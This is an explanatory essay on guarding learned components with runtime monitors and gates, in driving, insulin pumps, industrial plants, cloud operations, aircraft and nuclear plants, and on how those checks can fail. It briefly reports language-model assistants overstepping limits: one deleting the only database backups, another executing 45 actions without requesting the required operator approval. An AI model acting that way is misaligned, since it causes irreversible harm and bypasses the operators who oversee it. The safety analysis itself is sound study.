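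At level C and above, the team found gaps in areas such as structural coverage. One remedy it proposed was to add a dissimilar redundant channel so that the network needs only level D. This replaces objectives that engineers do not know how to meet with independence requirements that they know how to meet. Even at level D, the evidence was modest. The team labelled only about 50 real images by hand, and if the network made no errors on 50 images, that would show only that its error rate was below about 6 per cent.

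A conventional monitor adds work of its own. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, counted 83 software methods in ISO 26262, from coding rules to integration tests, and weighted them by how strongly the standard recommends them. Without a specification, developers can't use about half of the verification and testing methods. If they have a specification but can't interpret how the component works, they can't use about three-quarters of the verification methods. The lidar program has a specification and readable code, so its developers can use the full range of methods, and at ASIL D they would have to apply many of them.

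The safety case also gets larger. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote template arguments for autonomous systems that combine ML components with a safety monitor. The templates cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, the monitor, a learned sensor and later changes to the system. The monitor template has separate arguments for the guards that check the environment, the system's health and its behaviour, and another for why the guards work together. The report is 135 pages long, and a real project would still have to supply the evidence.

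### Whether added protection can lower safety

Critics of added protection argue that each new part can fail, act needlessly or interact badly with the others. The shuttle's figures show that these problems can outweigh the benefit. Suppose every missed obstacle leads to a collision unless something else stops the shuttle. With the network alone, the fleet would have about 365 collisions a year. Adding a lidar program that makes one false alarm per million checks would reduce this to about 131, nearly all of them rear-end collisions.

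Suppose a better network misses only one obstacle in 10,000. The network alone would cause about 37 collisions a year, but the lidar program would still cause 131, so the protected shuttle would have more than three times as many collisions as an unprotected one. A rear-end collision usually does less harm than hitting a pedestrian, so the designers should weigh severity as well as numbers. But the limit on needless stops must become stricter as the network improves. If needless stops caused only two rear-end collisions a year, the lidar program would prevent more collisions than it caused as long as the network missed more than about one obstacle in 180,000.

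Retraining a network can make the whole system less safe. In a driving experiment by Terrosi and colleagues, a retrained network was safer on its own but made the car more dangerous when a safety monitor was also in use. The monitor also raised false alarms in 0.4 to 1 per cent of the simulation's steps. At ten steps a second, that is one every 10 to 25 seconds on average, although the simulation did not let these alarms cause crashes. The researchers warn that a network might learn bold manoeuvres that it could complete safely but that would trigger risky emergency braking.

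An engineer whom Heyn and colleagues interviewed objected that safety had moved "from the model to the monitor", when it should come from both. A team that trusts its monitor may well accept a worse network, and would then rely on the monitor more often.

The main reply to these objections is that a simple monitor adds only limited complexity. The lidar program only has to detect solid objects in the shuttle's path. If the network later learns to recognise traffic lights or hand signals, the lidar program needs no new code, although engineers must still reassess the two together. *LabGuard* (2026) also suggests that monitors need not disrupt normal work. Its monitors for simulated laboratory robots with learned controllers had intervention rates of at most 0.5 per cent and did not reduce task success. That rate may be harmless for a robot arm that can pause, but it would be far too high for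 an emergency brake.

The reply weakens with each monitor the designers add. Three monitors that each just met the limit of one needless stop in 1,800 hours would together cause one about every 600 hours, so they would have to share the limit. Engineers would also have to check more combinations of parts for shared causes of failure. Three parts form three pairs, five form ten, and ten form 45.

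## Judgements that conventional software cannot check

Engineers turn to machine learning when nobody can write a complete specification for a task, so a sceptic can object that nobody can write a complete check for it either. For yes-or-no questions, this objection is close to a proof, because a complete check would itself solve the task. Suppose a conventional program could always tell whether a network was right to report a pedestrian in an image. Engineers could then discard the network, give the program the answer "pedestrian" for every image, and use its verdicts to detect pedestrians.

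The argument does not apply to tasks with many possible answers, any of which will do if it passes a simple test. If the shuttle's driving software chooses among five steering angles at each of 20 points, there are about 95 trillion possible paths, but checking whether a chosen path is clear takes only 20 comparisons with a map of obstacles. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to plans, schedules and program code. It does not matter how an AI system produced a design if conventional tools can verify it. However, an aerodynamic simulator might fail on an aeroplane with a different shape on each side, and no reliable tool exists for checking a strategy in a complicated real-world situation.

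Engineers can sometimes replace a hard question with an easier, more cautious one, as the lidar program does by looking for anything solid. Doing the same for a pedestrian's intentions restricts the shuttle much more. With the same illustrative figures as before, the faster shuttle needs 3.6 s to stop from 20 m/s, and someone walking at 1.5 m/s covers 5.5 m in that time. A rule that the shuttle must always be able to stop before anyone could reach its path would therefore make it slow down for nearly everybody on the pavement. To pass a person standing 2 m from its path, it would have to slow to 22 km/h, or to 8 km/h for a child who might run at 3 m/s. It can pass at 72 km/h only by relying on a prediction that the person will stay put, and conventional software cannot check that prediction.

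When a neural network looks for tumours in a lung scan, conventional software can check that the scan covers the whole lung and that any reported lump lies inside it. It cannot tell whether the lump is cancerous or whether the network has missed another one. Nor can it safely default to either diagnosis, since even the cautious choice of treating every shadow as cancer would send healthy people for needless biopsies. Doctors may eventually learn the truth from a biopsy or a later scan, but too late for a runtime check.

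### Guarding the ML component or assuring it

Bloomfield and Rushby contrast two approaches. In the "dependability" approach, engineers trust the ML component as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems, some of them conventional and strongly assured. In the "trustworthiness" approach, they try to assure the ML component itself through careful training, internal limits and examination. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the first but see a continuum between the two. A design's place on it depends on how much the safety case relies on the ML component.

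They do not think guarding is always enough, because many guards need ML to perceive the world. A self-driving vehicle has a perception part, which builds a model of the surroundings, and an action part, which uses the model to decide what to do. Conventional software can check a proposed action against the model, but if learned perception left a pedestrian out of the model, the check will pass an action that runs the pedestrian over.

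The difficulty disappears when the guard can measure what matters by conventional means. For example, a drone may be safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. Ordinary navigation and guidance systems can detect the boundary and turn the drone back. Designers can also change the task so that it doesn't need sophisticated perception, for example by running a shuttle on its own fenced track.

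The lidar program is a conventional guard, but it covers only some of the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that forward collisions are only one type of accident, and cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories. Some hazards involve no collision. San Francisco, for example, reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis obstructed emergency crews. A guard against collisions may need little information about their causes, because in the last second a vehicle can only brake or swerve, but braking does not clear the road for a fire engine.

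### Better networks and second opinions

If no conventional program can check a judgement, any reduction in errors must come from the ML component or another learned one. The National Academies' call for better components is therefore sound, and improvement lowers the risk even when nobody can measure by how much. Proving the improvement is harder. For fairly simple networks, researchers can guarantee that small changes to an image will not alter the answer, but Bloomfield and Rushby note that these methods do not yet scale to a car's object detector. Even with such a guarantee, a network can give the same wrong answer to every version of an image.

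Testing also provides less assurance for an ML component. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing and assessors know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failure is about one half. If they were already 95 per cent confident that it contained no faults, they can expect about 10*n* more hours without failure. Reviews and proofs can justify that confidence in a conventional program, but not in a network whose workings nobody understands in detail.

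Another option is to add a second learned channel with a different design and different training data. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that diverse systems are generally more reliable than single ones. But it is difficult to show how much diversity helps in a particular system, because some scenes are hard for every detector. Combining the channels is also awkward. If each keeps its own model of the road, their disagreements cause false alarms, but merging the models can introduce new errors. In the fatal Uber crash of 2018, the car's radar detected a woman pushing a bicycle 5.6 s before impact, but the software never correctly predicted her path, partly because it kept switching between sensors.

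Background knowledge can provide a simpler second check. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a program with the rule that bicycles are banned from motorways could reject a "bicycle" that is really a picture on the back of a lorry. The same rule would reject a real cyclist who strayed onto the motorway, so, like other plausibility checks, it should only make the vehicle more cautious.

Diverse channels are easier to justify when there is also a conventional backup, because developers then need to claim in the safety case only that the second channel makes emergency stops rarer. Suppose the main network mistakes an object ahead for a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake would stop the vehicle hard, but if a second learned channel reported an unknown obstruction, the vehicle could change lanes early instead. If the second channel caught half of the main network's misses,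 the hundred shuttles would make a necessary emergency stop about every two days instead of every day. The brake would protect passengers equally well even if the second channel caught none, though the ride would be less comfortable.

### What rules can bound in an insulin pump

In medical dosing, a rule can limit a learned component without being able to check its judgement. Suppose a learned controller runs an insulin pump for someone with diabetes, using a glucose sensor under the skin. One unit of insulin lowers this patient's blood glucose by 2.5 mmol/L, and the patient needs one unit for every 10 g of carbohydrate eaten. These and the following figures are illustrative.

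A conventional program could require that glucose stay at or above 4 mmol/L even if the patient eats nothing more:

dose ≤ (*G* − 4) / 2.5 − *I*

where *G* is the current glucose reading and *I* is the insulin from earlier doses that has yet to act. If *G* is 9 mmol/L and *I* is one unit, the pump may deliver at most one more unit, whatever the controller requests. As with the recoverable region of a vehicle, the guarantee does not depend on the quality of the learned part.

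Suppose the patient is about to eat 60 g of carbohydrate and needs six units. The rule blocks five of them. It would release more as the glucose rose, but injected insulin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect, so the patient would have high glucose after every meal. The designers could instead allow up to eight units at a time. But if the controller then predicted a meal that never came, the six units and the one already active would lower glucose by 17.5 mmol/L, nearly twice the patient's current level. Whether six units is the right dose or a possibly fatal one depends on whether the patient is going to eat, which the pump has no sensor to detect.

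| Question about a proposed dose | What conventional software can do |
|---|---|
| Is it above the pump's maximum? | Answer with certainty |
| Would it be dangerous without food? | Calculate the effect, if the glucose reading and the patient's sensitivity to insulin are right |
| Is the glucose reading right? | Compare it with a second sensor or a finger-prick test |
| Has exercise made insulin act more strongly? | Notice afterwards that glucose is falling too fast |
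| Will the patient eat, and how much? | Ask the patient |

The pump could ask the patient to confirm each meal before it delivers a large dose. The patient would then be responsible for the judgement that no rule can make, and could also get it wrong. If the patient confirmed 60 g but ate only 40 g, glucose would drop to 1.5 mmol/L, which is dangerously low.

The rule also fails if its input is wrong. If the sensor reads 12 mmol/L when the true value is 7, the rule permits 2.2 more units. Together with the unit already active, these would lower glucose by 8 mmol/L, which is more than the 7 the patient has. The controller and the rule use the same reading, so one sensor fault causes both to fail.

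Text produced by a language model can be wrong in a similar way. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that OpenAI's speech-to-text system Whisper can add phrases nobody spoke, which can put the wrong drugs in a patient's records. A conventional check could reject a drug that does not exist or a dose outside the normal range, but it would accept a normal dose of a real drug that the doctor never mentioned.

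### Gates for language models in industrial plants

Engineers are testing language models as assistants to plant operators. A model reads alarms and measurements and proposes an action, such as starting a spare pump or changing the target of an automatic controller. Because no specification defines the right action for every situation, engineers put conventional software between the model and the plant that can block a proposed action.

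Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, propose a set of gates for judging such actions separately from the diagnosis behind them. A model may correctly identify a loss of cooling in a reactor and still recommend something that breaks a procedure or relies on a suspect flow reading. The model has to submit a structured record of each proposed action, which must pass five gates:

| Gate | What the record must show |
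|---|---|
| T0 | It is complete and refers to items in the plant's description |
| T1 | The evidence it cites exists, is up to date and supports the action |
| T2 | It deals with the relevant hazard, or passes the decision to someone else |
| T3 | The model has the authority to propose the action, and the action follows procedure and meets the rules on reversing it |
| T4 | A simulation or a rule predicts no unacceptable physical consequences |

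An action that fails any gate is ruled out. The model may also propose to wait, verify a reading or call for help, and sometimes one of these is the only acceptable action. Poor evidence can reduce the model's authority, but a model output calling for stronger action cannot increase it. Engineers have to write the gates' fixed rules for each plant. Misra and colleagues warn that an incomplete procedure or a wrong limit in the plant's description can produce a misleading verdict.

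Two members of the same team tested the gates on a simulated chemical plant. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, gave four language models 20 fault scenarios, including pump failures, leaks and loss of cooling. Eleven conventional interlocks, which the models could not override, protected the plant throughout. Without any help, the plant stopped in 18 scenarios. With the language models, it stopped in the following numbers of scenarios:

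| Language model | No gate | Second call to the same model as judge | Simulation | T0–T3 | T0–T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, decisions at new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

The gates clearly helped Llama, the smallest model, but made little difference to the other models when those models decided only at new events. The researchers ran each combination once, so differences of one or two stops may be due to chance. In four scenarios with a single failed pump, Llama did nothing without a gate but started the spare pump within 2.5 minutes when it had to pass T0 to T3. The gates may therefore have helped by making the model fill in a record and try again, as well as by blocking bad actions.

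They also rejected proposals for faulty paperwork, such as missing procedure steps or evidence that was not in the plant's log. In a separate test, they blocked 12 of 20 deliberately inadmissible proposals. Of those 12, four would have bypassed a protective function, six involved drastic measures without the required evidence, and two skipped procedural steps.

In four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, no single permitted action that the researchers tried could keep the plant within its limits. A gate cannot create new options, so the right response was to call for help.

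*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for engineering simulation and space operations that gives language models a smaller role. A language model translates a person's request into a structured record. Narrower learned models propose how to carry out the request, and a rules engine checks units, ranges, preconditions and hard limits. A validated simulator or algorithm then makes the final decision.

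With this workflow, 74 of 100 airflow simulations of unfamiliar aircraft shapes converged to a solution, compared with under 1 per cent before. In tests of an earlier version, turning off the rules cut a measure of mesh quality near the aircraft's surface from 98 to 85 per cent. Turning off either of two learned parts cut it more, by 23 points for one and 18 for the other. These figures measure the quality of engineering work, not how many accidents the rules would prevent. For nuclear reactors, Grosvenor and colleagues have so far only designed a gate that would reject a command if the predicted fuel temperature were too high.

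A mistake in the first step could pass all these checks. If the language model recorded an altitude of 20 km when the engineer had asked for 30 km, the units and range would be fine and the simulation could be physically correct, but the result would be for the wrong altitude.

### Permitted actions that are wrong

Vyas and Mercangöz describe such an error in their simulated plant. A drum that collects liquid from a distillation column was leaking. GPT-5 nano, working without a gate, lowered the drum's target level. The new target was within the permitted range, but it made the controller draw more liquid from the leaking drum. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 minutes when nobody intervened.

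T0 to T3 do not predict what an action will do to the plant, so a harmful action with a proper record can pass them. T4 adds a prediction by running a simulation 30 minutes ahead, with and without the action. For each variable, it calculates a safety margin:

margin = (limit − value) / (limit − normal value)

The margin is 1 in normal operation and 0 at the limit. T4 rejects an action if the simulation crosses a limit or if the smallest margin ends up more than 0.2 below what it would be without the action. The column's normal pressure is 1.0 bar and its limit is 1.35 bar. If pressure is the critical variable and would reach 1.07 bar without any action, T4 rejects an action that would push it above 1.14 bar.

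The test conditions favoured T4, because the simulator was an exact copy of the simulated plant, which was paused while the simulator ran. Even so, simulating 30 minutes ahead may be too short. In another scenario, GPT-5 nano responded to a blocked vent with a series of changes that slowly emptied the drum, and the plant stopped nearly four hours into the run, after the fault had gone. The same thing happened when a second call to the model judged each proposal. A 30-minute simulation of the early changes would have ended before the point at which the plant stopped.

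Similar errors occur outside chemical plants. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built an assistant for a power-grid control room and tested it on a model of the Greek network. Their gate requires the assistant to run only approved tools, stay within a step limit, get the operator's approval before taking any action with side effects, and show only numbers that come from the grid software.

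The four rules held in all 590 runs of the main test, but the assistant still failed its task in 32 of them. In three of those failures, it proposed acting on one power line when the operator had asked for action on two. The gate correctly waited for approval, which left the operator to notice the missing line. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people who supervise automation tend either to ignore it or to trust it completely.

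The gate was still worth having. Without it, the same model carried out all 45 actions that needed approval, without requesting it, and only 39 per cent of its answers contained properly supported numbers. The 590 runs show that violations occur in fewer than about one in 200 runs under these test conditions, but they cannot show that the gate never fails.

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language models change the settings of a real air-handling plant in South Korea through a conventional safety layer. The layer checks that the model is allowed to change the setting, that the new value is in range, that nobody has recently changed a setting by hand, and that the change is neither too large nor too soon after the last one. The models reached the target conditions in 12 of 14 runs. These checks limit how far and how fast a mistaken model can move the plant, but a small change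 in the wrong direction still passes.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) uses other language models to look for such errors in cloud computing operations. In its example, an assistant needs to free disk space and finds a folder of backups called "active". The assistant takes the name to mean backups still in progress and deletes the folder, which held the only usable copies of a database. The assistant had permission to delete files, so an ordinary access check would let the command through.

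In this scheme, several models from different families review each proposal in roles such as security auditor or database administrator. Riskier proposals need stronger agreement, and some reviewers have a veto. In tests based on 500 scenarios, leaving out ambiguous ones, a single reviewer approved 18.5 per cent of the unsafe proposals, while the panel approved 0.3 per cent. The review typically took 1.5 to 4 seconds, which is acceptable for cloud maintenance but far too slow for an emergency brake.

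If each reviewer misses 18.5 per cent of unsafe proposals (*p*), two reviewers with uncorrelated errors would both miss 3.4 per cent. At a correlation of 0.5 they would both miss 11 per cent, and at a correlation of 1 the second reviewer would add nothing. For models of the same family, He and Yu assume a high correlation, up to 1, unless they have better evidence. Even if the panel missed only 0.3 per cent, an assistant that made one unsafe proposal a day would get one past it about once a year.

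The harm from a wrong but permitted action also depends on what protection remains after the gate. When the language model drained the leaking drum, an interlock shut the plant down. The interlock depended only on the level in the drum, which conventional software can check, and not on whether the model's reasoning was sound. There is no such protection against deleting the only backups, because no later check can restore them.

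## How cars, aircraft and nuclear plants divide the work

Car companies now let learned components drive on public roads, military pilots have let one fly a fighter, and nuclear engineers keep them out of the system that shuts down a reactor. The car companies have described their designs, mostly in blog posts, slides and product pages, but these sources contain much less information about how well the designs work.

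### Nvidia's two driving programs

Nvidia supplies the Mercedes-Benz CLA's driving software, a "Level 2" system that steers and brakes but that a human driver must supervise throughout. It runs two programs, or stacks, in parallel. An end-to-end network does the core driving by turning sensor data directly into a path. A "classical" stack, which handles perception, prediction and planning in separate steps, adds guardrails and redundancy. In the design Nvidia (2025) published for its Halos safety system, the car's controls receive either a validated plan from the network or a fallback plan from the classical stack.

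A part called the policy and safety evaluator chooses between them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it returns to "a simpler, safer guardrail system" when confidence is low, according to TechInformed. This is the Simplex arrangement, with switching based on a confidence estimate. But a network can be confident and wrong, as the detector was in the TRIM experiments. Grosvenor and colleagues argue that a learned model's confidence can never count as an independent check, because it shares the model's blind spots. Nvidia's design also checks for anomalies and broken guardrails, so confidence is probably not the only test.

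A "classical" driving stack can still contain machine learning. NVIDIA's safety report describes modular driving software that runs more than 20 neural networks at once, along with ordinary vision and robotics algorithms. If the fallback in the CLA works the same way, both stacks could miss a person who is hard for any camera-based network to detect. The most clearly conventional part is a set of rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking, that NVIDIA described in June 2026. Engineers can verify these rules, but if a neural network supplies the positions of obstacles, the rules can't respond to obstacles the network misses.

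The published evidence mostly concerns the platform that the driving software runs on. The certification company TÜV SÜD certified NVIDIA's operating system to ASIL D. It also found that the main chip meets ASIL D for design faults and ASIL B for random hardware failures. NVIDIA also calls the perception and planning stack "safety-certified", and its *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* lists an inspection laboratory that checks how other companies integrate its products. Certificates like these are good evidence that NVIDIA built the platform carefully, but they do not measure how often the end-to-end network proposes a dangerous path or what share of those paths the evaluator rejects.

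In the CLA, the driver makes up for some of this. If heavy rain affects the sensors, the system should hand control back to the driver, and if it detects serious danger, it should stop the car. A robotaxi with the same two stacks would have no driver to take over.

### Mobileye's rules and its fallback

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems, separates perception from what it calls driving policy. It reasons that perception errors are matters of fact, since two people will agree on whether there is a car ahead, while people can reasonably disagree about whether to yield at a junction. It therefore tries to make perception errors rare, and uses a set of formal rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to try to prevent policy errors altogether.

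RSS replaces predictions of what others will do with worst-case assumptions. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum distance is

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / 2*b* − *v*<sub>f</sub>² / 2*B*

where *v* is the following car's speed and *v*<sub>f</sub> the speed of the car ahead. The rule assumes that the following car may accelerate at *a* during its reaction time ρ and then brakes at no less than *b*, while the car ahead brakes at no more than *B*. Suppose that both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s² (illustrative figures). The distance is then 40 m. If regulators accepted the milder assumption that the car ahead never brakes harder than 6 m/s², it would drop to 32 m.

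A conventional program can check this rule exactly, and anyone can debate the choice between 40 m and 32 m. Mobileye wants regulators to make such choices, because a car that allowed for everything would be useless. On a street with parked cars on both sides, it would have to crawl in case a child on a fast electric bike shot out between them. But the guarantee holds only under the rule's assumptions. If the car ahead hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, the follower needs 65 m.

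Mobileye claims that a car following RSS will never cause an accident through its driving policy. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020), which uses RSS in its design, points out that RSS assumes perception detects every road user perfectly. The claim therefore does not cover accidents caused by missed obstacles.

Mobileye relies on redundancy for perception. Its *True Redundancy* describes two channels, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar, that each build a complete model of the surroundings. The company says the chance of missing a critical object is therefore the product of the two channels' miss rates, so it can validate each channel against a much easier target. If the goal is one failure in 100 million hours, testing the whole system directly would take 300 million hours without a failure. Two independent channels would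 need only one failure in 10,000 hours each, or 30,000 hours of testing. The saving disappears if the channels are not independent, and Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments cannot establish independence at such low rates.

The channels' outputs also have to be combined. A majority vote among three systems can settle whether to brake, but all three may differ on where the lane runs. Mobileye therefore gives the systems separate roles. A primary system plans a path, and a guardian system checks whether it is valid. If it is not, the car follows a path planned separately by a fallback system.

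Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, state a theorem about this design. If each of the three fails with probability at most ε, and they fail independently, the combination fails with a probability on the order of ε². The reason is that one failure is never enough:

- If only the primary is wrong, the guardian rejects its path and the fallback takes over.
- If only the guardian is wrong, it rejects a good path, but the fallback's path is also good.
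- If only the fallback is wrong, the car never uses it.

Any two systems failing together can defeat the design, so its failure probability is about 3ε², where ε is the failure probability of each system. If each system fails once per 1,000 hours, the combination fails about three times in a million hours. But if just 1 per cent of each system's failures came from a cause that affected all three, such as spray from a lorry, the combination would fail about 13 times in a million hours. The theorem is correct, but its result depends heavily on the assumption that the systems fail independently.

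Unlike the shuttle's emergency brake, the fallback is a second complete driving system that can keep going when stopping would be dangerous. It is also far too large for engineers to verify as they would a lidar program. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) argue that developers must show that the whole system fails no more often than human drivers and that it takes no unreasonable risks. They add the second requirement because statistics on human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so matching them is a low standard.

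### Waymo's learned check

Waymo's robotaxis have no human driver to take over. The company rejects using a single network to turn camera images directly into steering. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models hallucinate (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo therefore uses a separate onboard validation layer to check every path the learned driving model proposes and block any that breaks a limit or risks a collision.

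This layer looks like the conventional monitor in Simplex, but it is partly learned. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls it an "AI-based safety system". It checks paths against physical limits and traffic law, using techniques that include reinforcement learning. Conventional code may handle the physical limits, since it can easily calculate whether a car can take a bend at a given speed. The risk of a collision is much harder to calculate because it depends on what other people will do.

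The layer's independence from the driver is also uncertain. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the large model underlying the driver detects objects, predicts behaviour and plans paths, and also produces signals for validating those paths. If the layer relies on the same list of objects as the driver, it will miss any object the driver misses. Waymo could avoid this by giving the layer its own route from the lidar to the brakes, as in Perception Simplex, but its two posts do not describe one.

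The same concern applies to Waymo's testing. Its simulator and its "Critic", a learned program that searches recorded drives for bad behaviour, come from the same underlying model as the driver. The Critic may therefore overlook the same mistakes as the driver, although Waymo says it needs a good Critic to keep the driver from "grading its own homework". Human experts also review the results, and Waymo (2025) published the criteria it uses to decide whether a release is safe enough. Still, crashes on real roads are the evidence that depends least on Waymo's own models.

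### Waymo's road record

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, nearly two-thirds of them in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reported the result as 82 per cent fewer injury crashes.

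An outside study supports this. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police than human drivers had, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Companies must report even trivial contacts that a human driver would ignore, so the researchers had to filter the reports. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) explains that they discarded about a quarter because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or did not describe real crashes, then kept only those that a typical driver would have reported.

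Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers in one of the four cities, Austin. The company was still new there when the study period ended, so that result may rest on few miles. The researchers could not compare Waymo with its competitors because companies have to report crashes but not the miles they drive, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*.

A low crash rate does not rule out other failures. Fortune also reported that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Several had entered a section closed for construction, and one had tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the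 end of the month, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which did not yet have a fix, according to Carscoops (November 2026).

Nobody has publicly established whether the learned driver, the map or something else caused the freeway incidents. If the validation layer examines every path, as Waymo says, it accepted the paths taken in those incidents. That would not be surprising for a check based on physics and collision risk, because a closed lane can be empty, smooth and drivable. The incidents would also barely change a count of injury crashes.

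### What a fleet's record reveals about the conventional part

A crash rate measures the learned driver and its protection together. In terms of the earlier formula, it gives *p* × *q*, plus any crashes that needless interventions cause, and many different values of *p* and *q* have the same product. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes over some distance and a robotaxi fleet had 18, which matches Waymo's figure of 82 per cent fewer. Very different fleets could produce this record:

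| Illustrative fleet | Crashes with the learned driver alone | Share the check prevents | Crashes on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good driver, useless check | 18 | 0% | 18 |
| Average driver, good check | 100 | 82% | 18 |
| Dangerous driver, excellent check | 360 | 95% | 18 |

Regulators would want to treat these fleets very differently. The company could remove the check from the first fleet without harm, but a fault in the check would make the last fleet's cars more than three times as dangerous as human drivers. Sensors, maps, the choice of streets and the remote staff who help cars out of difficulty also affect the record. In a Level 2 car such as the CLA, the human driver prevents crashes too, so the software's share is even harder to isolate.

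To separate the two, engineers have to compare the system with and without its protection. *SafetyNet* (2021) did this in simulation with a learned planner and a rule-based fallback layer. The layer cut collisions by 95 per cent and close calls by 40 per cent, but made overly passive driving 29.5 per cent more common. It intervened mostly because the planned path left the drivable surface, came too close to other road users, or required steering that the car could not perform. A company cannot responsibly switch off its protection in traffic, but it could record all the paths that the check rejects, simulate what would have happened if the car had followed them, and publish the totals. The result would still depend on how realistically the simulated traffic behaved.

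Fleet records also need a very large number of miles to measure how often rare events happen. If a particular kind of accident had never happened in 271.3 million miles, its true rate could still be as high as one in 90 million miles, by the rule used earlier for tests without failures. That is roughly the rate of fatal accidents among human drivers in the US. The miles were also driven over several years with different versions of the software. Waymo retrains its models continually, and Terrosi and colleagues showed that retraining can change how many crashes a fixed monitor prevents, so the combined record may not accurately describe any single version.

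Waymo's crash record can establish that the whole system injured fewer people than average drivers would have, on the streets and with the versions the record covers. The count includes crashes that were someone else's fault, such as those in which another vehicle rear-ended a Waymo that had braked for nothing, so it already reflects part of the harm from false interventions.

### Aircraft keep a person or a fixed manoeuvre in reserve

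Airlines have adopted machine learning much more slowly than carmakers. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) reported that commercial aircraft contained no AI components, even in their entertainment systems. The most useful precedent for protecting a machine-learning pilot comes from the military and uses no machine learning.

US Air Force F-16s have carried the automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, since 2014. It continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to reach the last point at which it could avoid the ground, the system rolls it upright, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override the system.

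For example, a jet flying at 200 m/s in a 30° dive loses 100 m of height each second. Rolling upright takes one second, during which it loses 100 m. If it then pulls up with a net acceleration of 40 m/s², it follows a curve with a radius of 200² / 40 = 1,000 m and loses another 1,000 × (1 − cos 30°) = 134 m before it levels out. Recovery therefore needs 234 m of height, so the system can leave the pilot alone until about 2.3 s before impact, plus a safety margin. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, so they would find a system that stepped in much earlier a nuisance and would probably switch it off.

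Auto GCAS uses a recoverable region and a backup, with a human pilot in place of the ML component. It works regardless of whether the pilot has fainted, lost track of the horizon or made a mistake, and it would work the same way for a neural network.

Machine-learning software has flown the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. In 2023 it flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could switch the software off, and DARPA reported that they never had to do so during the dogfights. The flights showed remarkable skill, but they are weak evidence about rare failures. Acting as the backup is also demanding for safety pilots, because they have to tell within a second or two whether a violent manoeuvre is a mistake or a clever move.

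Civil projects give the machine-learning component less to do. A traffic detector such as PilotEye, from Avidyne and Daedalean, uses cameras and a neural network to find aircraft that transmit no signal, and shows them to the pilot, who decides what to do. If it misses one, the pilot is no worse off than without the device, unless having it has led the pilot to look out of the window less often. Boeing's experimental taxiing system steers the aircraft itself. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that the system detects obstacles with lidar and may use cameras to classify them, and that the crew can disconnect it at any time.

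Air traffic control follows the same principle. The US Federal Aviation Administration introduced its first AI-based airspace management system in September 2026. Grosvenor and colleagues note that human controllers are still responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

### Nuclear plants already have a conventional shutdown system

Reactor engineers have less reason to use machine learning for protection, because instruments can measure the conditions that matter: pressure, temperature, coolant flow and the rate of the nuclear reaction. If one crosses its limit, a simple circuit or program drops the control rods and stops the reaction. Like the controller of the chemical mixer, a learned component could run part of the plant without any control over this system.

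In digital reactor protection, identical channels vote on whether to shut the reactor down, and a programming error they share could make them all fail together. Grosvenor and colleagues cite Liu and Ma (2026), who identify such errors as the main common-cause concern and different designs as the established defence. Sizewell B uses this defence. A neural network copied into four channels would have the same problem, and nobody could find the mistake by inspecting its weights.

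In 2024, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission assessed where its existing guidance falls short for AI. According to Grosvenor and colleagues, the agency expects physics-based models, not learned ones, to fill roles that matter for safety. The concerns it lists include distribution shift, rare inputs, the difficulty of seeing inside a network, and the lack of an independent way to know the right answer in a test. The National Academies found the same difficulties in other fields. Grosvenor and colleagues work for a company that sells software designed around this division of roles, so they have an interest in presenting it as the official requirement. They acknowledge that the assessment is not a binding rule.

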